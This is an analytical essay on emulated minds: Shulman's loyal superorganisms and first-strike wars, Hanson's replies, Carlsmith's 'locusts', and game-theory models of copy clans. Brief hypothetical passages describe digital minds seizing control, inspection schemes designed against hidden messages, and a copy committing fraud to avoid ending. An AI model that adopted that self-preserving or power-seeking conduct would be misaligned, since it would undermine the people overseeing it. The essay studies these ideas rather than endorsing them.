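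Starting every copy from a tested saved state, and replacing it before its values drift, would also keep the group loyal. The tests could include staged temptations, with someone monitoring the worker's software as it responds. Emulations with such stable, shared aims could keep agreements among themselves without courts. For example, someone who improves a mind would normally need patents to stop copies of it from flooding the market and driving their own wages down. A superorganism could instead avoid making too many copies and spend the profit on further experiments.

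A superorganism needs members who will die for copies that exist alongside them, and Shulman thinks suitable people already exist. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought she dies. The survey question was about a person's successor, though, not a copy living at the same time. Shulman suggests that a soldier ready to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies would carry on her life's projects.

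He also argues that a founder needn't start out with any loyalty to a group. Suppose Anna cares only about her own future selves. She plans to make two copies, Beth and Clara, and cares about them equally. It would serve her wishes best if Beth and Clara each cared about the other as much as about herself, so before copying herself, Anna has a reason to adopt training that would produce this feeling.

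Once copying has driven wages down to the cost of hardware, a group with even a modest advantage can displace everyone else. Suppose a computer rents for $10 an hour, and an ordinary emulation can do $11 of work on it in that time. If a member of a superorganism can do $20 of work on the same machine, the superorganism will keep adding copies until the rent approaches $20. The ordinary emulation can then no longer afford to run, even though no one has stolen from her. If she owns her computer, she can stay on it, but she gives up nearly $20 an hour in rent. Shulman's argument therefore applies most strongly to emulations who live on wages, while owners face the slower decline that Bostrom describes.

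A country could ban superorganisms to protect its ordinary residents. Shulman doubts the ban would last if a rival allowed them and its economy pulled ahead within weeks. The first country might drop its ban to keep up, or the rival might disarm it.

### The war case

Shulman gives the example of a surprise attack that destroys a rival power but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. People who care about their own survival would refuse to risk it, while a superorganism would treat the loss as routine and use the spoils to build hardware for replacements. If its hardware doubled every month, it would return to its original size in a little over three months.

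The example leaves out third parties. If another power of the same initial size stayed out of the war, it would end up ten times as large as the attacker. If both then grew at the same rate, the attacker would never catch up unless it captured enough to replace most of what it lost. But the attacker has destroyed its target, so there may be little left to capture except land, energy and scrap. In a world of many powers, a first strike with losses this heavy seems to benefit mainly the powers that stay out. It makes much more sense when only two powers are left.

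The attacker also has to know in advance that a tenth of its population and enough of its archives will survive. If each such war carries a 5% chance of losing everything, a lineage that fights ten of them has about a 60% chance of surviving. Hanson's argument that selection favors people who are careful with the clan's whole estate applies even to a clan that doesn't care about its individual members, though many human conquerors would have accepted a 60% chance of survival.

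Backups matter at least as much as loyalty in this example. An emulation who doesn't care about any group might store a copy of herself in a distant vault and regard being restarted from that copy as survival, so she would expect to lose only a day's memories in the war. A population of such people could be as hard to deter as a superorganism if they trusted someone to restart them.

Their rivals would adapt. They could aim their retaliation at archives and factories, which a superorganism does value, or hide their weapons so well that no first strike could destroy them. More worryingly, they could attack first, because individuals who are sure a superorganism is about to strike face certain death if they wait and a 90% chance of death if they strike first.

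Shulman argues that the same loyalty could also keep the peace. Suppose two states that distrust each other, each run by its own superorganism, sign a treaty restricting dangerous technology. Joint teams containing copies from both sides inspect both territories. The teams run inside a program whose code anyone can read, which protects them from tampering, and every member has an independent way to raise the alarm. Their messages are short and public, to make hidden codes difficult. After each inspection, the members return to an earlier saved state and forget what they saw. A superorganism's inspectors would accept this erasure, though a human inspector might object. These restrictions let each state admit the other's inspectors without giving away its military secrets.

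If many superorganisms joined such a scheme, they could form a singleton, though the treaty would have to be working before either side felt ready to strike. Shulman thinks they would want to form one, because unrestrained competition would push them all into risky changes to their own software. They could also police whatever order they created with one loyal officer for every resident. He notes that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Superorganisms would thus reduce the danger of runaway competition but increase the danger that bad values rule everyone.

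### What Hanson's reply answers

In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that sharing values gets harder as groups grow. The parts of one brain share values better than the members of a family do, and colleagues in a firm share them better than the citizens of a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values tend to diverge, and someone has to find and remove the differences. He doubts that a mind's values can be separated from the rest of it and copied into every part of the system like a small file. Even if copying makes values easier to share, he says, this implies only that loyal groups will be somewhat larger than they are now, not that one of them will cover the world.

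Shulman's partial answer is that his groups don't need to find the values inside a mind, because they copy the whole mind and run each copy only briefly. Hanson argues that this has other drawbacks. The group will innovate less if one central emulation sends out short-lived copies and nothing they learn comes back. If copies instead stay in their jobs and learn, there may be no way to merge the lawyer, the welder and the nurse back into one person, and the copy who is best on average may be much worse at each job than that job's best specialist.

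A superorganism could keep a separate saved state for each trade, but it would have to test the loyalty of each one. Hanson moves slightly in this direction in a note he added later. He expects all the workers in some range of tasks to be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and to find it easier to agree on values. He sees no reason for the agreement to extend much further.

He also argues that genetic and cultural evolution have already adapted us to work in loyal teams, so more loyalty would probably reduce some other trait, such as mental agility. This argument seems weak because our ancestors never had the chance to die for an exact copy who would carry on with their memories, so selection could not have acted on that kind of loyalty. Self-sacrifice is common among ants and bees, whose workers seldom breed and instead help close kin to do so.

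Hanson's best point is that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the productivity gains. Farmers who couldn't grow enough food have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers often displaced them, without anyone needing to share values. Before copying herself, an emulation can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when she can no longer cover her expenses. Competition would favor people who accept such terms peacefully, but this demands much less of them than devotion to a superorganism. Someone must enforce the agreement in case the copy changes her mind. Such agreements also suit a copy made for an hour of legal work better than a million copies made for an experiment that leaves most of them impaired.

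None of these factors would do much to protect a country from the first strike Shulman describes. No court has authority over both powers, so contracts can't restrain them. Specialization matters only indirectly, because a less inventive power may have fewer or worse weapons. Scale does matter, because a nation-sized superorganism would be hard to keep loyal, but the attacker needs loyalty only from the people who control the weapons. If the other residents have no say, they needn't agree to die, and the danger then comes from a dictatorship that may not involve copying at all.

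Hanson quotes the war case as an example of the gains from coordination, and replies that people can coordinate without sharing values. But selfish individuals could coordinate a first strike too. They don't want to because they would probably die, and the example is frightening because that fear may not deter a superorganism. The neutral powers and uncertain retaliation described above are better reasons to doubt that the superorganism would attack.

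### A race for what nobody owns

Hanson's confidence in property and trade doesn't extend to resources without owners. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) considers colonists spreading through space. Each colony builds an economy at an "oasis", such as a star, and launches small craft called seeds toward other oases. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to arrive takes everything. Because nothing travels faster than light, people far behind the frontier have little control over those on it.

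In simplified form, the expected number of surviving offspring per colony is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources at launch, after fixed costs, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Suppose that a colony has a million units of resources, that a seed costs 10, and that one seed in a thousand survives. The colony launches 100,000 seeds and 100 of them found new colonies. It could afford to be more reckless. If it launched earlier, with fewer resources, or flew its seeds faster and lost more of them, it would still have descendants, and they would reach the next oases sooner.

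Any lineage that trades growth for speed pulls ahead of those that don't, and this continues until the leaders have no growth left to trade. In Hanson's notation, the leaders maximize x/T, the distance covered per generation divided by the time a generation takes, subject to G being at least 1. G is the average number of a colony's seeds that survive to found another colony. At the maximum it normally equals 1, even though a colony may launch thousands of seeds.

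A lineage that spends resources on anything except speed falls behind the leaders. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of settling down, if they have inherited their ancestors' preferences.

These colonists waste resources on an enormous scale, but they needn't steal. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that invading an occupied oasis is usually not worth it, even for a patient invader, so whoever arrives first can generally keep what they have taken. He thinks the colonists' lives would be as hard as those of most wild animals and most humans through history, but that they could still find value, nobility and happiness in them. He treats this scenario as a serious possibility rather than a prediction, giving at least a 5%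 chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

The race can be stopped only at the beginning. While the home economy is still growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced fleets to overtake colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows and enough different kinds of colonists are moving away fast enough, nobody can reward or punish them. Shulman gives this as a reason for emulations to form a singleton before they disperse.

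Most land, power stations and computers on Earth have owners, so the model applies there mainly to what is unclaimed. An emulation who wants more hardware normally has to buy or rent it. But if the law lets anyone take asteroids or the sunlight in space, the people who take them fastest will gain the most, including people who would never rob a neighbor.

### Whether humane people can copy the winners

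The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, separates two worries that writers in this tradition often conflate. The first is that some contests leave everybody worse off. For example, colonists might all prefer to travel slowly, but burn their resources to go faster because they fear losing the race. They share an interest in an agreement, even if it is hard to enforce. The second is that in some contests good values lose because they are a handicap, in which case the winners have no reason to make an agreement.

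Carlsmith was writing about a future with advanced AI, but his argument applies to any competitors. It begins with what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that good people can do whatever their rivals do to gain resources and then spend those resources differently at the end. A lineage of emulations that loves music could work as hard as everyone else for a century, then spend its time listening to music. In the colonization race, instructions to build happy worlds later would add almost nothing to a seed's weight. Even if they slowed the seed by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

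The assumption that agents can copy their competitors' strategies fails against what Carlsmith calls locusts, whose only aim is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a galaxy gets you to the next one 1% faster. Someone who wants to live in the first galaxy can't copy that strategy, because it would destroy the galaxy. She also can't negotiate a slower race, because a locust loses nothing it values by burning the galaxy.

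Carlsmith also lists more ordinary handicaps. Good people may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, have frail biological humans to protect, spend resources on making sure their descendants keep their values, and stop to think while others act. For emulations, preserving values across generations looks like the most serious problem. The music lovers' plan works only if somebody still wants to listen after a century of ceaseless work, which emulations could experience as a thousand centuries. Carlsmith notes that people who come to value power or growth for their own sake may gain an advantage, so competition would tend to make power and growth ends in themselves.

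One member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that competition often rewards goodness, since firms succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets weight preferences by the money behind them, and that the money may belong to agents that aren't conscious. Another audience member doubted that the good side is always the one handicapped. Carlsmith agreed that his method is slightly unfair, because he can choose the most dangerous rival from all possible value systems, whereas a real contest might never produce such a rival. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses on land.

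Carlsmith isn't sure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. That would make their world less empty than Bostrom's economy of modules, though Carlsmith finds it harder to believe that competition would preserve pleasure or kindness to the weak.

Carlsmith's remedy resembles Bostrom's, and it frightens him. Preventing locusts might require banning the creation of certain kinds of mind, or limiting reproduction and the settlement of space. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. The controls might lead to tyranny, or to a world in which nobody can try anything new. He still concludes that the best futures would require constraining competition a good deal.

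A commenter under the transcript thinks much of this control may be unnecessary. He puts about 80% on space combat favoring defenders, because attackers must use a lot of resources to cross vast distances, while whoever arrives first can protect a star system with a small part of its resources. On that view, leaving locusts uncontrolled would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The figure is a guess, and he grants that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets. Even if he is right about star systems, emulations can't rely on distance for protection, because rival clans may rent machines in the same building, separated only by a locked door or software.

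## Game-theory models of cooperation within and between clans

Clans that rent machines in the same building will probably trade with each other, whether or not they also fight. Game theorists often model such dealings as a donation game, in which each of two players can give the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c to herself. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) uses b = 3 and c = 1 in its simulations. With these values, each player gains 2 if both help and nothing if neither does. If only one helps, she loses 1 and her partner gains 3.

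A player saves 1 by refusing to help, whatever her partner does. Two selfish strangers who meet once will therefore both refuse, although each would have gained 2 if both had helped. The game is a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma. Exploiting a partner means accepting her help and giving nothing back, as when a client takes a contract the lawyer has drafted and never pays. The game covers many kinds of fraud but not robbery, because a robber's victim doesn't choose whether to help. Economists have other models for fights over property.

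To get from one game to a population, modelers use replicator dynamics. They assume that a type becomes more common when it earns more than the average and less common when it earns less:

growth rate of a type's share = its average payoff − the population's average payoff

For emulations, payoffs can represent hardware, because a clan that earns more can run more copies. The equation also assumes that offspring inherit their parent's type exactly, which is more accurate for copies than for children.

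### Why copies would help each other

Whether helpers gain on non-helpers depends on whom they meet. Assortment, written r, is the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper, minus the chance that a non-helper's partner is a helper. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if each type meets only itself. Alger and Weibull (2013) take this measure from the economist Bergstrom and build on it in *Homo Moralis*.

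A helper always pays c, and both types receive b when their partner is a helper:

helper's payoff = b × (chance that a helper's partner helps) − c

non-helper's payoff = b × (chance that a non-helper's partner helps)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves r × b − c, so helping spreads when r × b is greater than c. This is a form of Hamilton's rule. The biologist William Hamilton argued in 1964 that a gene for helping can spread if the relatives who receive the help are likely enough to carry it too.

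With b = 3 and c = 1, helping spreads whenever r is above one third. Suppose only 1% of the population are helpers and r is 0.5. A helper then meets another helper 50.5% of the time, while a non-helper meets one only 0.5% of the time. Helpers average 0.515 per dealing and non-helpers 0.015, so helpers multiply even though they are rare.

For full siblings, r is one half, so selection favors accepting a loss of 1 to give a brother a gain of more than 2. For exact copies who deal only with each other, r is 1 and the rule becomes b > c, so selection favors any act that helps the recipient more than it harms the helper. A copy would give up an hour to save another copy 61 minutes, without a contract or any expectation of a favor in return. She would also agree to stop existing if the clan gained slightly more from her hardware than she lost, which is roughly how the members of Shulman's superorganisms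 behave.

But r depends on who has the helping trait, and copies of the same person may not all keep it. Suppose a tenth of a clan's copies have drifted into accepting help without giving any, and nobody can tell which ones. Within the clan, a shirker is then just as likely as a helper to meet a helper, so r has fallen from 1 to 0 even though all the copies descend from one person. Shirkers earn 1 more per dealing than helpers. The clan might still outgrow one made up entirely of shirkers, but helping would decline within it unless the clan caught the shirkers or kept replacing its members with fresh copies of a tested saved state.

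### Why outsiders get no protection

Suppose that a share s of each copy's dealings are with her own clan, and the rest are with strangers she will never meet again. A parochial clan helps only its own copies, and a generous clan helps everybody. Both earn b − c from each dealing at home. Abroad, both receive b whenever they meet a stranger who helps strangers, but only the generous clan pays c. The parochial clan therefore earns more per dealing by

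(1 − s) × c

The formula omits the proportion of kind strangers because both clans benefit from them equally. If half of all dealings are inside the clan, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Outsiders who help strangers | Parochial clan | Generous clan |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Half | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The parochial clan's payoff is 0.5 higher in every row. If each unit of payoff made a clan's hardware grow 10% faster per copying round, parochial clans would have an advantage of about 5%, enough for a rare variant to take over. As parochial clans spread, the population moves down the table. Selection favors the type with the higher payoff at every step, but each clan's payoff falls from 2 when all clans are generous to 1 when all are parochial.

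The formula assumes that each clan is a small part of the population, so both clans meet the same mix of strangers. If there are only two clans, one parochial and one generous, each meets only outsiders of the other type, and the gap grows to (1 − s) × (b + c), or 2.

Loyalty among copies makes this problem worse. A clan whose members cheated everyone, including each other, would earn 1 less per dealing than the parochial clan, because it would lose the gains from cooperation among its own copies. Selection under Hamilton's rule therefore removes clans that cheat everyone and leaves clans that treat their own copies well and outsiders badly.

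However, a cheat gains only 1 by withholding help that would have been worth 3 to her partner. A court that caught one cheat in twenty could remove her advantage with a fine of just over 20. Hamilton's rule also applies to dealings between clans, so if generous clans sought each other out enough to raise r between clans above one third, cheats would lose their advantage and generosity toward outsiders would spread.

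### Morality when partners are hard to identify

A copy can follow a parochial rule, helping only her own clan, if she knows whether she is dealing with another copy. In an anonymous market she might not know, and would need one rule for everybody. If half of her dealings are inside the clan, a clan that helps everyone earns 0.5 more per dealing than one that helps no one, although it would earn less than a parochial clan if copies could recognize each other.

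Alger and Weibull prove a more general result about preferences. They imagine a person, whom they call *homo moralis*, who is torn between her own payoff and doing what would be best if everyone did the same. She puts a weight k on the moral goal:

utility = (1 − k) × her actual payoff + k × her payoff if her partner acted as she does

In the donation game, helping lowers the first part of her utility by c and raises the second by b − c, so she helps when k × b exceeds c. Alger and Weibull find that the stable weight k equals r, the degree of assortment. In a population with that weight, a rare newcomer with different preferences can at best match the residents' payoff, because the residents already act in the way that would give the newcomer the highest payoff.

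At r = 0.5 the stable person is half moral and helps when b is 3 and c is 1, but the stable person at r = 0.2 refuses. Complete selfishness is stable only when r is 0, at least in games where one player's choice affects the other's payoff. The economists think some assortment is common, because people tend to deal with kin, neighbors, former schoolmates and those who share their religion.

This result is weaker evidence that clans would treat outsiders well than it might seem, because it assumes that players can't see each other's types. Emulations could often recognize their copies. If they did, and dealt with everyone else at random, r would be 1 within the clan and 0 outside it. The same reasoning would then favor a person who is fully moral toward her clan and selfish toward strangers, which is again the parochial strategy.

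Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) dispute the theorem itself in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, giving a counterexample and a way to repair the result. They also show that the result fails if players can randomize or coordinate on different roles. If players can randomize, any stable preference leads them to act like ordinary altruists, who put some weight on their partner's payoff. The disagreement matters little for the donation game, because an altruist who values her partner's gains at half her own will give up 1 to provide 3, just as a half-moral person will.

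### Meeting the same trader again

Strangers who meet repeatedly can punish each other. Let w be the chance, after each dealing, that the same two traders will meet again. Suppose that each of them helps until the other refuses, and never helps her again after that. If they keep helping, each can expect 1/(1 − w) meetings, counting the present one, and earns b − c in each. A trader who refuses now earns b once and nothing afterwards. She does at least as well by helping if

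(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b

which simplifies to w ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of meeting again must be at least one third. At exactly one third, she expects half a further meeting, and each meeting is worth 2. By refusing she would save 1 today and lose 1 later.

Repetition can therefore make helping an outsider worthwhile "even without external enforcement", as *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* puts it. The same paper discusses tit-for-tat, the strategy that won the best-known early computer tournaments. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then repeats its partner's last move.

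But a good equilibrium may be hard to reach from a bad one. Suppose nearly everyone refuses to help outsiders, and a few fair traders arrive who help each person until that person cheats them. Each fair trader loses 1 the first time she meets a cheat, then learns to avoid him. If traders meet at random, fair trading spreads once about 6% of the population practices it when w is 0.9, but only once half does when w is 0.5.

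Copy clans could get past this hurdle with smaller losses. A clan whose members pool their records loses 1 to each dishonest clan instead of 1 to each dishonest individual. Clans would also meet again much more often than individuals do. A copy made for one hour's work may never see her client again, but the client can expect to do business with her clan next week. Hanson thinks a large family of standardized workers might have an advantage in building a reputation, presumably because a client who has hired one lawyer knows roughly what to expect from her copies.

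*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* points out that if players know how many rounds there will be, mutual refusal is the only equilibrium. Both refuse in the final round because they have no later rounds to protect. That makes the round before it effectively final, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Short-lived copies know roughly when they will end, so repetition can keep them cooperating only if their behavior affects someone who will still be around.

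### Making the whole clan pay

Shared liability gives a short-lived copy something to lose if she cares about her clan. Hanson suggested banning credit for a defaulter's relatives and lending to a copy family as a whole, and he noted that the law would have to permit such arrangements.

Suppose that a trader can gain 1,000 by fraud, that victims catch 5% of frauds, and that her future trade is worth 10. If she trades alone, fraud costs her 5% of 10, or 0.50 on average, and she should obviously commit it. Now suppose that she belongs to a clan of 10,000, each with future trade worth 10, and that customers will abandon all of them if they catch one. The expected loss is

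0.05 × 10,000 × 10 = 5,000

The fraud now costs the clan 4,000 more than it brings in. It would break even at 2,000 copies, so on these numbers a customer should prefer to deal with a big clan.

If the chance of detection falls below 1%, fraud becomes profitable again, even for the clan of 10,000. The hypothetical accountants who audited each other's work could easily push that chance below 1%.

Shared liability also works much better against isolated frauds than against a coordinated one. The clan's trade is worth 100,000, and customers can take it away only once. If 100 copies cheat on the same day, they gain 100,000, which covers the loss even if customers are certain to catch them. If all 10,000 cheat, they gain 10 million. Customers would have to limit how much they entrusted to one clan at a time, or demand a deposit large enough to cover a coordinated fraud. A clan that had behaved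 perfectly for years could still be waiting until it could steal more than it stood to lose.

Collective punishment also creates problems for honest clans. If each of 10,000 copies has a one in 10,000 chance per year of making an innocent mistake that looks like fraud, the clan has about a 63% chance of at least one such mistake each year. Permanent boycotts would destroy many honest clans, so proportionate fines seem better. A rival might also steal a copy and make her commit fraud to ruin her clan's reputation.

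A member tempted to cheat may not share the clan's interests. If she keeps the 1,000 for herself while her relatives bear almost all of the expected loss of 5,000, she will hold back only if she values a relative's money at more than about a fifth of her own. A copy made this morning probably would, but one who split from the original a century ago, in subjective time, might not. Hanson expects some families of copies to be very loyal, while others "might fight constantly". A clan that can't rely on affection would have to police its members and report the frauds it found instead of hiding them.

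A copy who will end tonight can't spend what she steals, so if she steals, it is probably for somebody who will outlive her. When that somebody is her clan, shared liability works well, because the loyalty that tempts her to steal for her relatives also makes her reluctant to endanger their trade. A copy who has decided that she doesn't want to end, and needs money to keep running, is more dangerous. Fraud could pay for her survival, and if she has stopped caring about her clan, shared liability won't deter her.

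### Extortion and why it backfires among copies

Repeated dealings can also help a bully. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player dictate how the gains are divided. Their payoffs differ from those in the donation game above. Each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5.

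An extortioner remembers only the previous round and chooses her next move partly at random. One of the strategies in the paper works as follows:

- after both cooperated, she cooperates with probability 11/13
- after she cooperated and her partner refused, with probability 1/2
- after she refused and her partner cooperated, with probability 7/26
- after both refused, never

These odds ensure that, over many rounds, her average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as her partner's does, whatever he does. He can raise his score only by cooperating more, which raises hers three times as much. If he never cooperates, he gets only 1. His best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives him about 1.91 and her 3.73.

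Press and Dyson tested this kind of strategy, with a stiffer demand of five to one, against a partner who kept making small changes that raised his own score. In every run, he ended up giving the extortioner her maximum score. A partner who understands what she is doing can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their scores, in the hope that she will settle for less. His refusal is pointless if she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention.

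Extortion does badly once it becomes common, because extortioners then play against each other more often. Two extortioners cooperate until the first round in which both refuse, and neither cooperates again. Adami and Hintze (2012) point out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that each therefore gets 1 point per round in the long run. Two ordinary cooperators get 3 each.

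Adami and Hintze show how a strategy can win every contest against a rival and still die out. They test a related coercive strategy, which holds every opponent's average score at 2, against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The coercive player averages 2.45 to Pavlov's 2. But two Pavlov players average 3 against each other, while two coercive players average only 2. Pavlov therefore earns more overall in any mixture of the two, and it drove the coercive strategy to extinction from every starting mixture they tried. Simulations with 1,024 individual players gave nearly the same result.

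To study what replaces extortion, Stewart and Plotkin started populations of 100 with extortioners and let players copy more successful strategies, with occasional random changes. The populations evolved toward generous strategies, which reward cooperation and punish refusal only mildly. A generous player earns less than any partner who takes advantage of her, but generous players do very well with each other. When players could use any strategy that depends only on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

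This is encouraging evidence about a world of many traders who can't recognize each other. Copy clans may be different, because an extortioner who recognizes her own copies can cooperate with them. Adami and Hintze also tested this by giving their coercive players a tag to identify each other. Against players who always refuse to cooperate, the tagged players win if they start with more than 20% of the population. Against rivals who also recognize and cooperate with their own kind but refuse everyone else, they must start with more than 69%.

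Those rivals play a parochial strategy, and they usually beat the extortioners because they never give outsiders anything. An extortioner holds a parochial partner's score at 2 but earns only 0.75. If both types had half of their interactions with their own copies, the 69% threshold would stay the same, since both treat their copies equally well. The 20% threshold would disappear, because players who always refuse to cooperate gain nothing from meeting each other. An extortionate clan could then displace clans with no internal loyalty even if it started out rare. A smarter extortioner might also stop dealing with partners who never cooperate, so the 69% threshold may not hold in general.

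Adami and Hintze expect recognition to give extortioners only a temporary advantage, because others can forge the tag and the extortioners must then agree on a new one. Extortioners could also recognize each other by a pattern of moves, which requires a longer memory. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) reports that some strategies trained by simulated evolution developed such "handshakes" without anyone designing them. Copied minds might keep their tags secret longer than these simple programs, because they share memories that no outsider has. A rival could still learn the secret by stealing one copy.

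Extortion also has better prospects when extortioners and victims belong to separate populations, according to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012). The paper gives the example of a host species that enslaves the organisms living inside it. The hosts play only against these organisms, so they avoid the ruinous games against each other. A clan that owned computers and dealt mainly with tenants from other clans would be in a similar position.

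Stewart and Plotkin found that extortion can succeed in very small populations, where hurting a rival improves a player's standing almost as much as earning more does. A world with a trillion emulations could still be a very small population in this sense if five clans made all the important decisions.

### Minds that others can read

Copies have an unusual reason to cooperate even if they meet only once. Two that separated a minute ago can expect to reason alike, so if one decides to help, the other probably will too. Each can therefore choose as if she were choosing for both. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) trace this argument to the 1960s in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and note that decision theorists dispute whether similarity of mind alone is enough. The argument weakens as copies accumulate different experiences, and it gives them little reason to help a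 stranger who thinks differently.

Strangers might cooperate if they could read each other's minds. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a game in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative equilibrium, both players submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Both programs then cooperate, and if one player switches to any other program, the other player's program refuses to cooperate.

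Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. It is the narrowest form of the parochial strategy, and they compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". The strategy is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an example in which a programmer adds a comment that has no effect on what the program does, and the original then refuses to cooperate with the new version. Emulations who used such a rule would stop cooperating with their own copies within seconds, as soon as their memories differed.

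FairBot, the alternative that Barasz and colleagues examine, cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate with it. If two programs tried to simulate each other instead, each would have to simulate the other's simulation, and neither would finish. Looking for a proof avoids this regress because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P.

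Let P be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other. If P had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can prove this implication from the two programs' code, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of P. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates. A player who replaced her FairBot with a cheat would gain nothing, because the other FairBot would find no proof that the cheat would cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same reasoning to treat a pair of FairBots as an equilibrium.

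Two FairBots can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. FairBot therefore avoids CliqueBot's main weakness and, in principle, removes the advantage of a parochial clan. A parochial emulation whose mind outsiders could inspect would get no help from them, because they could see that she would not help them.

Being able to read each other's minds doesn't protect everyone from exploitation, though. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect because FairBot could safely exploit that program. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would refuse to cooperate with a program that always refuses. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits the program that always cooperates. An emulation whom employers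 have selected for docility might resemble that program, in which case anyone who read her mind would learn that they could safely cheat her.

When minds can read each other, an extortioner can also gain strength. Her victim might refuse her terms in the hope that she will relent, but if he can see that she never will, he has no reason to hold out. The victim would have the advantage if he could show in advance that he would never accept an unfair split. Mutual refusal and many unequal arrangements are also program equilibria, so the ability to read each other makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee that it will be fair.

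A more basic objection is that nobody may be able to read an emulation well enough to predict whether it will cooperate. FairBot looks for a proof about a program written to make such proofs possible, but Hanson's scenario assumes that engineers can run a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They could have the complete file and still not know whether the emulation would keep a promise. Emulations may also be harder to read than humans in some ways. Hanson points out that they might consciously control their faces, hiding the small signs people now use to detect lies.

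Honesty can still be the better strategy when readers make mistakes. Suppose that most traders help only those they judge honest, recognize every honest trader, and spot a cheat with probability a. In a single dealing with one of these traders, an honest person earns b − c, while a cheat earns b if he escapes notice. Honesty earns more on average when a is greater than c/b, which is one third with the usual numbers. Hamilton's rule has the same threshold, because in both cases cooperation is worthwhile when helpers are sufficiently more likely than cheats to receive help. If readers also mistake one honest trader in five for a cheat, they must spot at least 47% of real cheats for honesty to remain the better strategy. An emulation's staged tests and work records might well make that possible, even without any theory of the brain.

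Forgery is harder to deal with, because any fixed test rewards cheats who can pass it. A trader might show an honest saved state and send a different copy to do the deal, or show her real mind and change it afterwards. To prevent this, someone trustworthy has to control the machine she runs on until the deal is finished. Honest people also take a risk by opening their minds to inspection, since a customer who receives the complete file can copy it and put the copies to work. Inspection inside a sealed machine, like the one Shulman's treaty teams work in, would reduce that risk, but the traders would first have to agree on who builds the machine.

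## Economic models of production, theft and secure property

Biologists use the hawk–dove game to model fights over a single prize, which the donation game leaves out. Two individuals compete for something worth V to each. A hawk always fights, and a dove leaves if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, the winner gains V and the loser is injured and loses C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves share it.

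If an injury does more harm than the prize is worth, the population settles at a mixture of hawks and doves. A lone hawk among doves wins every time, so hawks multiply, but then they meet each other more often and get hurt. According to *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, the stable proportion of hawks is V/C, where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from an injury. If V is 2 and C is 10, hawks make up one fifth of the population.

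C would be lower for minds with backups. Hanson points out that soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death, and that their commanders would lose only bodies and brains, not experience and skills. If backups cut C to 2.5, four fifths of the population fights, and if they cut it to 2 or less, everyone fights.

Making injuries less harmful lowers the average payoff at first. When C is 10, only 4% of meetings turn into fights, and the average payoff is 0.8. When C is 2.5, 64% do, and the average is 0.2. The average reaches zero when C is 2 and rises again below that, because everyone is already fighting and the fights do less damage. Backups would therefore do the most damage if they reduced the harm from an injury enough to make fighting tempting but still left that harm large.

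### Respect for owners

These figures assume that neither side has a prior claim. In 1976 the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker added a rule they called "Bourgeois", under which an owner fights and an intruder yields. If everybody follows it, nobody gets hurt. An intruder who breaks the rule has to fight an owner and can expect (V − C)/2, instead of the zero he gets by leaving. The rule is stable as long as C is greater than V.

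With C at 10, an intruder who fights loses 4 on average. With C at 2.5 he loses 0.25, so the rule barely holds. Backups that would turn four fifths of a lawless population into fighters therefore need not cause any fights among people who respect ownership. But if C falls to 1, the intruder gains 0.5 and the rule no longer holds.

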